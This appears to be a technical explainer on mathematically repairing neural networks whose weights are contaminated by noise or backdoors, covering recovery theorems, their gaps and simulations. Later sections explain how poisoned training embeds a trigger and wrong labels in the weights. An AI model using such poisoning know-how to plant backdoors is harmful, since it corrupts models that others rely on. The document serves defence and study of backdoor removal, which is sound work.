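Wⱼ ← Wⱼ − (γ/(d√p)) βⱼ Σᵢ rᵢ ψ′(Wⱼ · xᵢ) xᵢ

In these formulas γ is the step size, rᵢ is the current error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ on example i, and ψ′ is the slope of ψ. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't.

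In ordinary training, the developer keeps the weights that this procedure produces. Gao and Lafferty also analyse a two-stage version, in which the developer runs the same procedure, freezes the hidden weights, resets every output weight to zero, and then runs gradient descent on the output weights alone. The second stage in effect trains a linear model on the features that the hidden layer has learned.

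The noise model is the same as for linear models and applies to all pd hidden weights and p output weights. The owner sees only the contaminated weights, Θⱼ for hidden unit j and η for the output layer.

### Repairing one layer at a time

The repair starts with the hidden layer. For each unit j, the owner subtracts the starting weights from the contaminated ones and looks for the weighted sum of training inputs that best explains the difference:

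ṽⱼ = the v that minimises ‖Θⱼ − Wⱼ(0) − (v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Adding the fitted sum to Wⱼ(0) gives the repaired weights W̃ⱼ. This is the least absolute error fit used for linear models, carried out p times. The p fits do not depend on one another, so a computer can run them in parallel.

The owner then passes the training inputs through the repaired hidden layer. Each input xᵢ gives a list of p features, hᵢ = (ψ(W̃₁ · xᵢ), …, ψ(W̃ₚ · xᵢ)), and these lists form the design matrix for the output layer:

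ũ = the u that minimises ‖η − β(0) − (u₁h₁ + … + uₙhₙ)‖₁.

The repaired output weights β̃ are β(0) + ũ₁h₁ + … + ũₙhₙ. The hidden weights have to be repaired first, because contaminated ones would produce wrong features, and the fit tolerates heavy noise only when its design matrix is correct.

The owner therefore needs the training inputs and the starting weights W(0) and β(0), or the random seed that generated them, but not the labels or ε. After two-stage training, zero replaces β(0), so the only starting weights the owner needs are W(0).

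The method needs the starting weights, as a small example shows. The single training input is x = (1, 2, −1, 1, −2), and a hidden unit starts at (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0). Training adds 0.5x, which gives (0.8, 0.8, −0.4, 0.9, −1). Noise then changes the second weight to 3.8 and the fourth to −1.1. Subtracting the starting weights leaves (0.5, 4, −0.5, −1.5, −1), which is the earlier example with scattered noise, so the fit gives the coefficient 0.5. Without the subtraction, dividing the three untouched entries by the matching entries of x would give 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5. The unknown starting weights would act as noise on every entry, and the method can't recover the coefficient in that case.

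### Why the output layer is harder

In the update rule for Wⱼ, every factor except xᵢ is a single number. The errors, the slopes and the output weight vary during training, but they only change how much of each input the step adds. The total change Wⱼ − Wⱼ(0) is therefore a weighted sum of the n training inputs, as in a linear model. The recovery theorem for linear models applies, with the d weights of one hidden unit in place of the p parameters.

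For normally distributed inputs, this requires d to be much larger than n/(1 − ε)², up to a logarithmic factor. All p fits also have to succeed at once, but the chance that a given fit fails falls exponentially with d. The number of units p therefore matters only through its logarithm, and it is enough for (log p)/d to be small. The hidden layer doesn't have to be wide, and its weights can have moved any distance.

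The output layer would be just as simple if its features stayed the same. In a random feature model, the developer never trains the hidden layer, so every update to the output weights β is a weighted sum of the same n feature vectors. Gao and Lafferty proved exact recovery for this case too. When the hidden layer is also trained, its weights change after each step, so the next update to β uses different features.

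Suppose there is one training example and three hidden units, whose features at the first step are (0.5, 1, 2). The output weights change by a tenth of these features, (0.05, 0.1, 0.2). The hidden weights then change, the features become (0.6, 0.9, 2.1), and the next step adds (0.06, 0.09, 0.21) to the output weights. The total change, (0.11, 0.19, 0.41), is not a multiple of either feature vector. Dividing it by the newer features gives 0.18, 0.21 and 0.20, so no single coefficient fits all three weights exactly, even without noise.

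Two-stage training removes this problem. Once the hidden weights are frozen and the output weights are reset to zero, gradient descent can only add up multiples of fixed features. The developer has to do this before the contamination, because the second stage needs the labels and an owner who has only the inputs can't add it afterwards.

### How great width keeps the weights near their starting values

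Recovering the output layer after ordinary training depends on the features having barely moved. Suppose the network's output on some example has to change by 1. If each of the p output weights moves by about 1/√p in the right direction, the factor 1/√p in the network formula makes each unit contribute about 1/p, and the p contributions add up to about 1. Each weight therefore has to move less in a wider network. The same reasoning applies to the hidden weights.

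Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. The kernel is a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the prediction on another, and in very wide networks it stays almost constant during training. Gao and Lafferty derived explicit bounds for networks of finite width. For ReLU, they are in Theorem B.1, which assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution in d dimensions and that the labels lie between −1 and 1. The labels can otherwise be anything. If

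n log n/d, n³(log p)⁴/p and γn

are all sufficiently small, then with high probability the following bounds hold for every hidden unit j and after any number of steps t:

‖Wⱼ(t) − Wⱼ(0)‖ ≤ 100n log p/√(pd)

|βⱼ(t) − βⱼ(0)| ≤ 32n√(log p/p)

‖y − f(t)‖² ≤ (1 − γ/8)ᵗ ‖y − f(0)‖²

Here y is the list of labels and f(t) is the list of predictions after t steps. The last bound implies that the training error goes to zero, even though the loss is not convex and gradient descent could in principle get stuck.

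The proof uses induction on training steps to show that the weights stay close to their initial values and the error keeps shrinking. One training step changes the predictions f by γ(H + G)(y − f) plus a small remainder, where H is the part of the kernel that comes from the hidden weights and G the part that comes from the output weights. At the start, H is close to half the identity matrix because random inputs with far more dimensions than there are examples are nearly perpendicular. Correcting the prediction on one example therefore barely changes the predictions on the others. While H stays close to its initial value, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, so the steps shrink too, and their total length stays bounded however long training lasts. H can't change much while the weights have moved only a short distance, so if both claims hold up to one step, they hold at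 the next.

ReLU makes this slightly harder to prove because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. When a hidden unit switches on or off for some example, its contribution to H changes abruptly. The proof limits the effect of these changes by showing that, for any one example, the share of units close enough to the jump to switch is at most of order n log p/√p.

The cube of n arises because small changes accumulate over the examples. The recovery theorem requires that any change in the coefficients alter a substantial share of the output weights, for trained features as well as random ones. Training can weaken this property by an amount of order n^(3/2) log p/√p, which is negligible only if p is much larger than n³.

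### The recovery theorems for ReLU

Theorem B.2 covers ordinary training. It keeps every condition of Theorem B.1 and adds that (log p)/d and ε√n must be sufficiently small. With high probability, the repair then restores the hidden weights exactly, and the average squared error of the output weights satisfies

(1/p)‖β̃ − β‖² ≤ C n³ log p/p

for some constant C, where β denotes the output weights before the noise.

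Theorem B.3 shows that, under the same conditions, repair after two-stage training restores both layers exactly with high probability. Whether the guarantee is approximate or exact therefore depends only on whether the developer retrains the output layer.

Ignoring logarithms and assuming small training steps, three requirements remain:

- p is much larger than n³.
- d is much larger than n.
- ε√n is small.

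As with linear models, the theorems put no numbers on these requirements.

The approximate guarantee is weaker than it looks, because an owner could meet it by replacing the contaminated output weights with their initial values, β(0), which would discard everything the output layer had learned. By Theorem B.1, training moves each output weight by at most 32n√(log p/p), so the average squared change is at most of order n² log p/p, which is already below the error that Theorem B.2 allows. A small error per weight also doesn't ensure similar predictions, since the network learned through many tiny weight changes in the right directions.

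The steps of the proof support a much tighter bound than the theorem states. The proof treats the drift of the features as a small error bⱼ in each output weight and shows that the average size of these errors is at most a constant multiple of n² log p/p. An extension of the recovery theorem (Theorem 6.1) then limits the error in the fitted coefficients to 4/(λ(1 − ε)) times that average, where λ is the constant from the spread condition, Condition B. For ReLU, the average squared error in the output weights is then of order n⁵(log p)²/p². When p is much larger than n³, this is far smaller than both n³ log p/p and the error from restoring β(0). The argument still has a gap, because the proof uses the starting features as the design matrix while the algorithm uses the final ones, but the two are close enough that the order of the bound should not change.

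### Why tanh tolerates more noise

Theorems 5.1 to 5.3 give the corresponding results for tanh. The bounds on how far the weights move are the same as for ReLU, but the conditions differ, especially in how they treat ε. Every quantity in the table has to be sufficiently small.

| Purpose | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights near their starting values | n log n/d; n³(log p)⁴/p; γn | n/d; n³(log p)²/p; γ(1 + n⁴(log p)²/p) |
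| Additional conditions for repair after ordinary training | log p/d; ε√n | log p/d; √((n/d) log(ed/n))/(1 − ε); n² log p/(p(1 − ε)) |
| Additional conditions for repair after two-stage training | log p/d; ε√n | log p/d; √((n/d) log(ed/n))/(1 − ε); n log p/(p(1 − ε)); (n/p)(log p/(1 − ε))^(4/3) |

(In the tanh column, the proof appears to need slightly more than the last two conditions when ε is very close to 1.)

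With ReLU, the fraction of contaminated weights, ε, has to be well below 1/√n, which is far less than 1% for 10,000 training examples. Making the network wider does not relax this limit. With tanh, ε may approach 1 if p and d are large enough, as in a linear model.

The difference between tanh and ReLU comes from the balance condition, Condition A, which requires the pulls of many corrupted weights to largely cancel. They cancel for tanh because a tanh feature is positive as often as negative. A ReLU feature is never negative and averages about 0.4, so if noise raises many output weights at once, they all pull the coefficients in the same direction. The average of the p feature rows is then close to (0.4, …, 0.4), whose squared length is about 0.16n however large p is. To satisfy Condition A, the constant σ² has to grow in proportion to p. The noise term in the recovery theorem, εσ√(n/p),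 is then of order ε√n.

For two-stage training with tanh, the proof uses a symmetry that ReLU lacks. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), reversing the signs of both Wⱼ(0) and βⱼ(0) leaves hidden unit j's contribution to the output unchanged. Training then proceeds as before, except that this unit's weights have opposite signs throughout. Both versions of the starting weights are equally likely, so the trained features are equally likely to appear with either sign. This symmetry condition can replace the balance condition in the recovery theorem.

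The limit for ReLU is probably stricter than necessary. The proof compares the most that the corrupted weights could lower the total error with the least that the untouched weights could raise it, though these extremes occur in different directions. In any single direction, a corrupted weight can lower the error by no more than an untouched weight with the same features would raise it. So if random noise hits clearly fewer than half the weights, the untouched ones should raise the error by more than the corrupted ones lower it in every direction, once the network is wide enough. Gao and Lafferty don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from replacing one inequality in their proof with a simpler one. Beyond one half, ReLU does seem to be at a disadvantage, because large positive noise in most of the output weights would outweigh the rest in the direction of the average feature.

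The approximate result for tanh is also inconsistent. Theorem 5.2 bounds the average squared error of the output weights by a multiple of n² log p/(p(1 − ε)), but its proof ends with n³ log p/p. The earlier steps of the proof support the theorem's smaller bound. They limit the error in the coefficients to a multiple of n² log p/(p(1 − ε)), and for tanh the average squared error in the weights is of the order of that quantity squared, which is smaller still because the theorem assumes the quantity is small. The extra factor of n would make sense for ReLU, whose features can magnify squared errors by that much, so the proof's last line may be left over from the ReLU version.

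### Simulations

Gao and Lafferty tested the repair on tanh networks with n = 50 training examples, various widths p, and inputs of dimension d = p/2. Each result is an average over 100 trials.

After two-stage training, they measured how often the repair restored every weight of the network. As ε increased, the success rate fell from high to low, as it had for linear models, but at lower levels of noise. They attribute this to the number of weights that must all be correct at once, which grows with p². The choice of d probably contributed too, since each hidden unit has only p/2 weights, half as many as the output layer, from which to determine 50 coefficients. In a linear model, halving the number of parameters raises the share that must stay untouched by a factor of about √2.

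After ordinary training, the authors measured the average squared error in each layer instead of the rate of exact recovery. The results agreed with the theory and suggested that the growth conditions on p and d are stricter than necessary. The requirement that p be much larger than n³ comes from the analysis of gradient descent, not from the repair, and the authors expect that a better analysis could relax it.

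They also simulated random feature models with 50 and 100 examples, again using tanh. For each p, they set d to p, 2p/3 and p/2, and the results were practically the same. Repair of the output layer seems to depend on the number of features, p, and hardly at all on the input dimension, d.

ReLU gave similar results when the features were centred, meaning that each feature's average value had been subtracted. Centring restores the cancellation that tanh provides automatically. The network has to be trained with centred features, because the trained output weights lie in the span of the features used in training. This has little downside, since subtracting a constant from each feature only shifts the network's output by a constant. But Theorems B.2 and B.3 are about uncentred ReLU features, so only simulations support the claim that centring removes the strict limit on noise.

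### Learning and extracting networks are different problems

Some other research tries to recover ReLU networks from labelled examples, without seeing the weights. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for normally distributed inputs and networks without biases whose output weights are all positive. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives a similar result. Both methods aim for accurate predictions and may return a network with up to twice as many hidden units as the original. When output weights can have either sign, the running time of the known algorithms grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, and Diakonikolas and colleagues list as an open question whether a fast algorithm exists for the case without biases. Weight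 recovery avoids this difficulty because the owner has a damaged copy of the weights and knows the weights from which training began.

Extraction by queries assumes that someone can submit chosen inputs to a network and observe its outputs. In *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka gave an efficient method for producing a network that behaves almost identically to any given ReLU network with one hidden layer. Recovering all the original weights is impossible in general, because two hidden units can be so similar that no fixed number of queries would be enough to tell them apart. Trained networks are often easier to extract. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues extracted nearly one million parameters from an image classifier that returned only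 its predicted class. Neither method would help the owner of a contaminated network, because the outputs come from the contaminated weights and a perfect extraction would copy the backdoor too.

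## What changes when the network is convolutional?

Lu and colleagues extended Gao and Lafferty's method to a convolutional ReLU network with one hidden layer. The repair works the same way and the theorems look almost the same, but recovery is harder. Recovery needs surplus parameters, and convolution reduces the number of parameters by sharing one small kernel across the whole image. Each kernel has only as many weights as a patch has numbers, while every patch of every training image adds another direction in which training can move those weights.

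### The model and its "biases"

The network has p kernels and cuts an input of d = mk numbers into m patches of k numbers each, which don't overlap. Write xₛ for training input s and Pᵢ for the matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the i-th block of k numbers, so that Pᵢxₛ is patch i of that input. During training, the network computes

f(x) = (1/√p) Σⱼ βⱼ Σᵢ ReLU(Wⱼ · Pᵢx).

The starting values are random, as in the fully connected case, with variance 1/k for each kernel entry and 1 for each output weight.

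The model has no biases in the usual sense of numbers added before ReLU. The theorems cover two sets of parameters, the kernels W and the output weights β. In the abstract, however, Lu and colleagues write that the method recovers both "weights and biases". The same wording is in the workshop version, *Enhancing Healthcare Model Trustworthiness Through Theoretically Guaranteed One-Hidden-Layer CNN Purification* (Lu, Huang and Wang, 2023), and in the abstract of the journal version, published in March 2025.

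The hidden layer could easily include real biases. A bias acts like a weight on an extra pixel that always equals 1, so the owner could append a 1 to every patch and run the same fit. Each kernel would then have k + 1 weights, but the number of unknown coefficients would stay the same.

### Why every patch counts as a training example

One step of gradient descent changes kernel j by a multiple of

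βⱼ Σₛ rₛ Σᵢ ψ′(Wⱼ · Pᵢxₛ) Pᵢxₛ,

where rₛ is again the current error on input s and ψ′ the slope of ReLU. The total change in the kernel is therefore a weighted sum of patches, where in a fully connected network it was a weighted sum of whole inputs.

The patches of one image need separate coefficients because a kernel may respond to some of them and not to others. Suppose the only training image has the patches (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −2) and the label 0.2. The network has one kernel, which starts at (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and a fixed output weight of 1. The kernel's products with the two patches are 0.4 and −0.1, so it responds only to the first patch. The output is therefore 0.4 and the error is 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, training subtracts 0.1 times the first patch, which gives the kernel (0.1, 0.1, −0.1).

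Now the products are −0.1 and 0.3, so only the second patch counts. The error is 0.1, and training subtracts 0.05 times the second patch. The total change is (−0.1, −0.05, −0.1), which isn't a multiple of either patch or of their sum (1, 1, 0). An owner who wants to reproduce this change needs two coefficients for one image.

The design matrix for the kernels therefore has one column for every patch of every training input:

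A_W = [P₁X, P₂X, …, PₘX].

X is the matrix whose columns are the n inputs, so A_W has k rows and mn columns. The least absolute error fit for each kernel has k equations and mn unknowns, compared with d equations and n unknowns in a fully connected network, so mn replaces n and k replaces d in the theorems.

The output layer is different. The network adds up each kernel's responses before it applies the output weight, so each image supplies just one list of p features:

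A_β = [h₁, …, hₙ], with hₛ = Σᵢ ReLU(WᵀPᵢxₛ).

This matrix has p rows and only n columns. The owner computes it from the repaired kernels and fits the output weights as before.

The number of patches still affects the output layer, because ReLU responses are never negative. When a kernel sums its responses over m patches, the average total grows in proportion to m, but the differences between images grow only in proportion to √m. The features of different images therefore become more alike, and noise that pushes most output weights upward is harder to distinguish from a real change. This suggests that the limit on noise should tighten, with ε√n replaced by ε√(mn), as it is in the theorems.

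### Smaller patches leave less redundancy

Recovery of the kernels depends on the number of unknowns per weight, mn/k, which equals m²n/d because k = d/m. Cutting the same images into m patches therefore makes recovery as hard as multiplying the number of training images by m² would in a fully connected network.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and Lu and colleagues used 99 training images in their experiments.

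| Patches per image (m) | Weights per kernel (k) | Unknowns per fit (mn) | Unknowns per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 99 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 392 | 198 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 196 | 396 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 49 | 1,584 | 32 |

With four patches, there are already more unknowns than weights. The patches usually span every direction in which the pixels vary, so the fit can reproduce almost any contaminated kernel exactly, including its noise. To restore the ratio in the first row, the owner would have to use about 6 images instead of 99.

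Kernels in practical networks are often much smaller than this, and their patches overlap. A kernel that covers 3 × 3 pixels of a grey image has nine weights and fits into an MNIST image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions. The change in the kernel is still a weighted sum of patches, but one handwritten digit usually contains enough different patches to span all nine dimensions. The training data then place no restriction on the kernel that the repair could use. Lu and colleagues chose patches that don't overlap to simplify the proofs, but the requirement that patches be large may matter more in practice.

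### The three theorems

As in the fully connected case, the theorems assume normally distributed inputs and bounded labels. Theorem 1 requires the first three quantities in the table to be sufficiently small, and Theorems 2 and 3 add the same requirement for the other two.

| Fully connected | Convolutional | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| n log n/d | mn log(mn)/k | Keeps the training data nearly perpendicular and the kernels redundant |
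| n³(log p)⁴/p | (mn)³(log p)⁴/p | Keeps the weights near their starting values |
| γn | γmn | Keeps gradient descent stable |
| log p/d | log p/k | Lets all p kernel fits succeed at once |
| ε√n | ε√(mn) | Limits the noise in the output layer |

**Theorem 1** is about training and doesn't involve noise. With high probability, the following bounds hold for every kernel after any number of steps t:

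|βⱼ(t) − βⱼ(0)| ≤ 32mn√(log p/p)

‖Wⱼ(t) − Wⱼ(0)‖ ≤ 100mn log p/√(pk)

‖y − f(t)‖² ≤ (1 − γ/8)ᵗ ‖y − f(0)‖²

As before, these bounds keep the features of the output layer nearly constant. The constant in the second bound is 100 in the theorem but 160 at the end of its proof. This discrepancy does not affect the conditions, which hold only up to unspecified constants.

Under ordinary training, the repair restores the kernels exactly, and the average squared error of the output weights is at most a constant times (mn)³ log p/p (Theorem 2). As in the fully connected case, an owner could meet this bound just by resetting the output weights to their starting values β(0).

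Theorem 3 covers two-stage training, which ends by retraining the output layer from zero. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, the repair then restores both layers exactly.

The strict limit on noise comes from the output layer alone. For the kernels, a lemma in the appendix requires only that mn/k be small enough compared with (1 − ε)², up to a logarithm. As in a linear model, the share of contaminated kernel weights can therefore be close to 1 if the patches are large enough.

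The proof of Theorem 1 has a gap when an image has more than one patch. To show that training converges, Lu and colleagues need bounds on two matrices that describe how a training step on one image changes the predictions on the others. To derive these bounds, they add an image's patches and then apply ReLU, whereas the network applies ReLU to each patch and then adds. If a kernel's products with two patches are 1 and −1, the network gets 1 + 0 = 1, but the calculation in the appendix gives ReLU(0) = 0.

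With a single patch, the two calculations agree, and the theorem reduces to that of Gao and Lafferty. With several patches, a rough calculation suggests that a corrected proof would need similar conditions, except that the step size would have to be much smaller than 1/(m²n) instead of 1/(mn). The gap affects only the claims about training and the output layer. It doesn't affect exact recovery of the kernels, because the change in a kernel is a weighted sum of patches whether or not training converges.

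### How wide would the network have to be?

Lu and colleagues don't work out what the condition on (mn)³(log p)⁴/p means for an actual network, but it is easy to put numbers into it. Take n = 5 inputs, m = 5 patches and p = 500 kernels, which are sizes typical of their simulations. Then (mn)³ = 15,625, the natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.21, and its fourth power is about 1,490. The quantity that should be small is

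15,625 × 1,490/500 ≈ 47,000.

Widening the network reduces the quantity slowly, because the logarithm grows too. It falls to 1 at about 3.7 billion kernels, and even 1 may not be "sufficiently small". With k = 150, a network that wide would have more than half a trillion weights, trained on five inputs. For mn = 99 (99 training images with one patch each), the quantity falls to 1 at about 510 billion kernels.

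The logarithms in this condition matter more than the cube, although theorists often leave them out and summarise such a condition as "p much larger than (mn)³". At 3.7 billion kernels, (log p)⁴ is about 235,000, fifteen times as large as (mn)³.

The bounds in Theorem 1 are also uninformative at realistic sizes. For p = 500 and mn = 25, they allow an output weight that starts at around 1 to move by up to 89.

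The method still recovers weights in networks with a few hundred kernels, so the width condition is far from necessary. As in the fully connected case, the condition comes from the analysis of gradient descent, not from the repair itself.

But this also means that the theorems don't explain why the experiments succeed. None of the networks that Lu and colleagues tested comes close to meeting the conditions for guaranteed recovery of the output layer, so whether the repair works on a particular network still has to be tested experimentally.

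### Tests with random noise

In the first experiments, Lu and colleagues drew n = 5 inputs from a normal distribution and cut each into m = 5 patches. They trained networks of various widths with patches of k = 50, 100 and 150 numbers, using both ordinary and two-stage training. Then they added noise with mean 1 and variance 1 to a fraction ε of the weights, repaired the networks and measured the average size of the remaining error over 100 trials.

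The kernels could be recovered under more noise when the patches were larger, and the output weights could be recovered under more noise when there were more kernels. This agrees with the design matrices, which have k rows for the kernels and p rows for the output layer. Both layers were more likely to be recovered when noise was low, for example when ε was below 0.2.

Theory can give a more precise prediction for the kernels. Patches of normally distributed inputs are independent and normally distributed, so fitting each kernel is the same problem as repairing a linear model with 25 training examples and k parameters. The formula that matched the linear-model simulations predicts that repair switches from success to failure at about 19% noise for k = 50, 40% for k = 100 and 50% for k = 150. The switch is gradual in fits this small, so some kernels should fail at noise levels well below these.

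The output layer has a different limit. With this noise distribution, about 84% of the changes are upward. If the fit shifts all the output weights up slightly, in proportion to their average features, its error falls for the 84% of contaminated weights with upward noise and rises for the other 16% and for all the untouched weights. The shift reduces the total error when 0.84ε is larger than 0.16ε + (1 − ε), which happens above ε ≈ 0.59. Below that, a wide enough network should allow exact recovery after two-stage training if the kernels are already correct. The theorem is much stricter and requires ε√(mn), here 5ε, to be small.

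In another experiment, Lu and colleagues fixed n = 5, p = 500 and k = 200 and varied the number of patches, m. Both layers withstood more noise when there were fewer patches. For the kernels, the same formula predicts a limit of about 57% with 5 patches, 40% with 10 and 19% with 20. The experiment understates how much smaller patches reduce the tolerance for noise, because it kept k fixed and lengthened the inputs as m increased. With images of a fixed size, k would shrink as m increased.

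The next experiments used real images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Each test used 99 training images from three classes, the same noise distribution and 10 trials. Pixels are neither normally distributed nor independent of their neighbours, so these tests go beyond the theorems even apart from the width of the networks. On MNIST, networks with more kernels again tolerated more noise in the output layer.

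### Repairing with fewer images

On both datasets, Lu and colleagues also varied the number of images used in the repair, keeping the training set at 99 images. Whether the repair images came from the training set or from outside it, the repair withstood more noise when it used fewer of them. They attribute this to the theorems' conditions, which are easier to meet when n is small.

In the theorems, the repair uses all n examples in the training set. Gao and Lafferty allow substitute data only if the span of those data contains the span of the training inputs. A handful of images generally can't meet this condition, so the clean weights may lie outside the set of solutions that the fit can produce.

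A small example with one patch per image shows the trade-off. Training on two inputs has changed a kernel by 0.5 times the first input plus 0.1 times the second. Noise then corrupts three of the five entries (in bold).

| Entry | First input | Second input | Clean change | Contaminated change | Repair with both inputs | Repair with the first only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | **−1** | −1 | 0.45 |
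| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.9 | **4** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.93 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | **−1.5** | −1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

With both inputs, the fit has enough freedom to follow the noise, and entries 1 and 4 are wrong by 1.6. With only the first input, the fit has a single coefficient, which comes out as 0.45, and no entry is wrong by more than 0.15. Without noise, the one-input repair would still return the same slightly wrong answer, whereas the two-input repair would be exact. Using fewer images therefore makes the repair less sensitive to noise, but only approximate.

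Images from outside the training set have the same drawback. The owner would need about as many independent patches as there are varying pixels in a patch to be sure of covering the span of any training set, and then the fit would have no redundancy. The good results with outside images are therefore probably approximate too. They are still plausible because images of the same few classes resemble one another, so a weighted sum of some images of the digit 0 can come close to another image of a 0.

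The error measure makes these results hard to interpret. With no repair images, the method returns the starting weights, whatever the amount of noise, and the only error is the distance that training had moved the weights. In a wide network this distance is small. With 500 kernels, each output weight typically needs to move by only about 0.04, while the noise changes a contaminated weight by about 1.4 on average (root mean square). A network reset to its starting weights would therefore have a low weight error even though it had lost everything it learned. To find out whether repair with a few images preserves what the network learned, one would have to compare it with such a reset or measure the repaired network's accuracy.

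## Do real backdoors fit the noise model?

Real backdoors fit the noise model only partly. Lu and colleagues argue that contaminated networks "can be viewed as benign models with additional poisoning parameters", whether the attacker poisoned the data or edited the weights. This is always true as arithmetic, since one list of weights can be subtracted from another. But the theorems also require that there is a definite clean network to recover, that most of its weights survived unchanged, and that the changes do not depend on the training inputs. Random memory faults come close to meeting all three conditions. Poisoned training fails the third and usually the second, although a very small trigger damages the hidden layer less than one might expect.

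The backdoor experiments don't settle whether real backdoors fit the noise model, because Lu and colleagues use ε there for the share of poisoned training images instead of the share of contaminated weights. The two shares are barely related, since a single poisoned image can change every weight in a network.

### Is there a clean network to recover?

If someone damages or edits a finished model, the clean network is the model as it was before the change. But when the backdoor comes from poisoned training, no clean network ever existed. One could define it as the network that the same program would have produced from the same starting weights without the poison. This definition is ambiguous, because the program could either leave out the poisoned images or train on the originals with their correct labels, and the two choices give different weights.

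Even clean fine-tuning runs on the same dataset can produce models with very different weights. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each copy they computed the task vector, which lists how much fine-tuning changed every weight. Task vectors for the same dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.56, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If two task vectors have equal length, this similarity means the fine-tuned models are about 95% as far from each other as each is from the original model.

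Exact recovery after poisoning would thus mean finding one arbitrary set of weights among many that would serve the owner equally well. The weaker claim that some removable change carries the backdoor has better support. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored CLIP encoders a little further on 2,000 triggered images, used the resulting weight change to estimate the backdoor's direction, and subtracted a multiple of it. The attack success rate fell below 2% for three kinds of trigger on three datasets, and the models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy on average. However, this analysis counts whatever remains after the subtraction as "clean". Nothing shows that the remaining weights match those that clean training would have produced, and the lost accuracy suggests that they don't.

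### What poisoned training does to the hidden layer

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Gao and Lafferty work out how poisoned data change the weights. The following derivation uses only their observation that gradient descent adds up multiples of the training inputs.

Take a fully connected hidden layer. Write xᵢ for a clean image and xᵢ + tᵢ for the same image with the trigger, so that tᵢ is zero on every pixel the trigger leaves alone. Training changes the weights of a hidden unit by

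Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢ(xᵢ + tᵢ) = (Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢxᵢ) + Σ bᵢtᵢ.

The sums with aᵢ run over the clean examples and those with bᵢ over the poisoned ones. The bracketed part lies in the span of the clean images if they include the original versions of the poisoned images. The last sum is zero except on the trigger's pixels.

Lu and colleagues' trigger covers the first five pixels of the image, so in a layer with 784 weights per unit it can contaminate only 0.6% of each unit's weights in this sense. All the others follow a pattern that clean images could have produced. The recovery theorem doesn't apply, because the contamination depends on the data through the coefficients bᵢ. But Karmalkar and Price's worst-case inequality does apply, and it guarantees that the fit will return the part in brackets if, for every possible error in the coefficients, the untouched pixels outweigh the trigger's pixels.

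The case is even simpler if the trigger's pixels are black in all clean images. Their rows in the design matrix are then zero, so no combination of clean images can change the weights on those pixels, and the repair returns these weights to their starting values. In the three-pixel network, the weight of 3 on the corner pixel would return to 0, which would remove the backdoor.

Convolutional layers are a less favourable case, because the same five pixels affect a larger share of a smaller kernel's weights. With patches of 49 numbers, that share is about 10%. If the patches overlap and the kernel has only 3 × 3 weights, it applies all nine weights to trigger pixels as it moves across the image, unless the trigger is at the image's edge.

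### The wrong labels stay

The part in brackets differs from what clean training would have produced because the attacker's labels determined the coefficients bᵢ. The fit keeps these coefficients, since they multiply ordinary images.

A linear model shows how much this matters. Suppose N poisoned images share a trigger t, all images have length 1, and the images and the trigger are perpendicular to one another. Let τ be the squared length of the trigger and y the attacker's label. If training starts from zero and fits every example exactly, each poisoned image gets the same coefficient b. The model's output on a poisoned image is b from the image itself plus Nτb from the trigger, which all N images have reinforced. Setting this equal to y gives

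b = y/(1 + Nτ).

Repair removes the trigger's contribution and leaves b. On the clean original of a poisoned image, the repaired model therefore still outputs the fraction 1/(1 + Nτ) of the wrong label. With τ = 0.05, that is 95% for a single poisoned image, 50% for 20 and 17% for 100. So a strong, frequent trigger absorbs most of the false lesson and takes it along when it goes, while a weak or rare one leaves the network with false beliefs about the images themselves. (Real images of the same digit resemble one another, and the correctly labelled ones would counteract some of this.)

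Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reach a compatible result by a different method. They analyse the training of a two-layer network on artificial images, each of which has one informative patch among patches of noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger and switches the label. The update to each kernel splits into parts along the informative features, the trigger and the noise. The poisoned examples push the feature part in the wrong direction. Early in training, the net push towards the right features is proportional to n − 2N, where n is the total number of examples and N is the number of poisoned ones. With 5% poison, this push is 90% of its value in clean training, but with 30%, the largest share that Lu and colleagues tried, it is 40%.

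Li and Liu prove that the network learns both the task and the backdoor if the poisoned share is small and the trigger is strong enough. They can neglect the wrong labels because they assume N is tiny compared with n. However, their model does not support the noise model's assumption of sparsity, because their trigger fills a whole patch and can therefore change every weight in a kernel.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

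Some triggers are faint patterns that cover the whole image. The sum Σ bᵢtᵢ then changes almost every weight, so exact recovery is impossible.

Such a change can still have low rank. If the attacker adds the same pattern t to every poisoned image, the weights of each hidden unit change by some multiple of t. The contamination of the whole layer is then a matrix of rank one, described completely by t and one multiplier per unit. In a layer of 500 units with 784 weights each, up to 392,000 weights change, but 1,284 numbers describe the change. Least absolute error fitting favors changes with few nonzero entries and makes no use of low rank.

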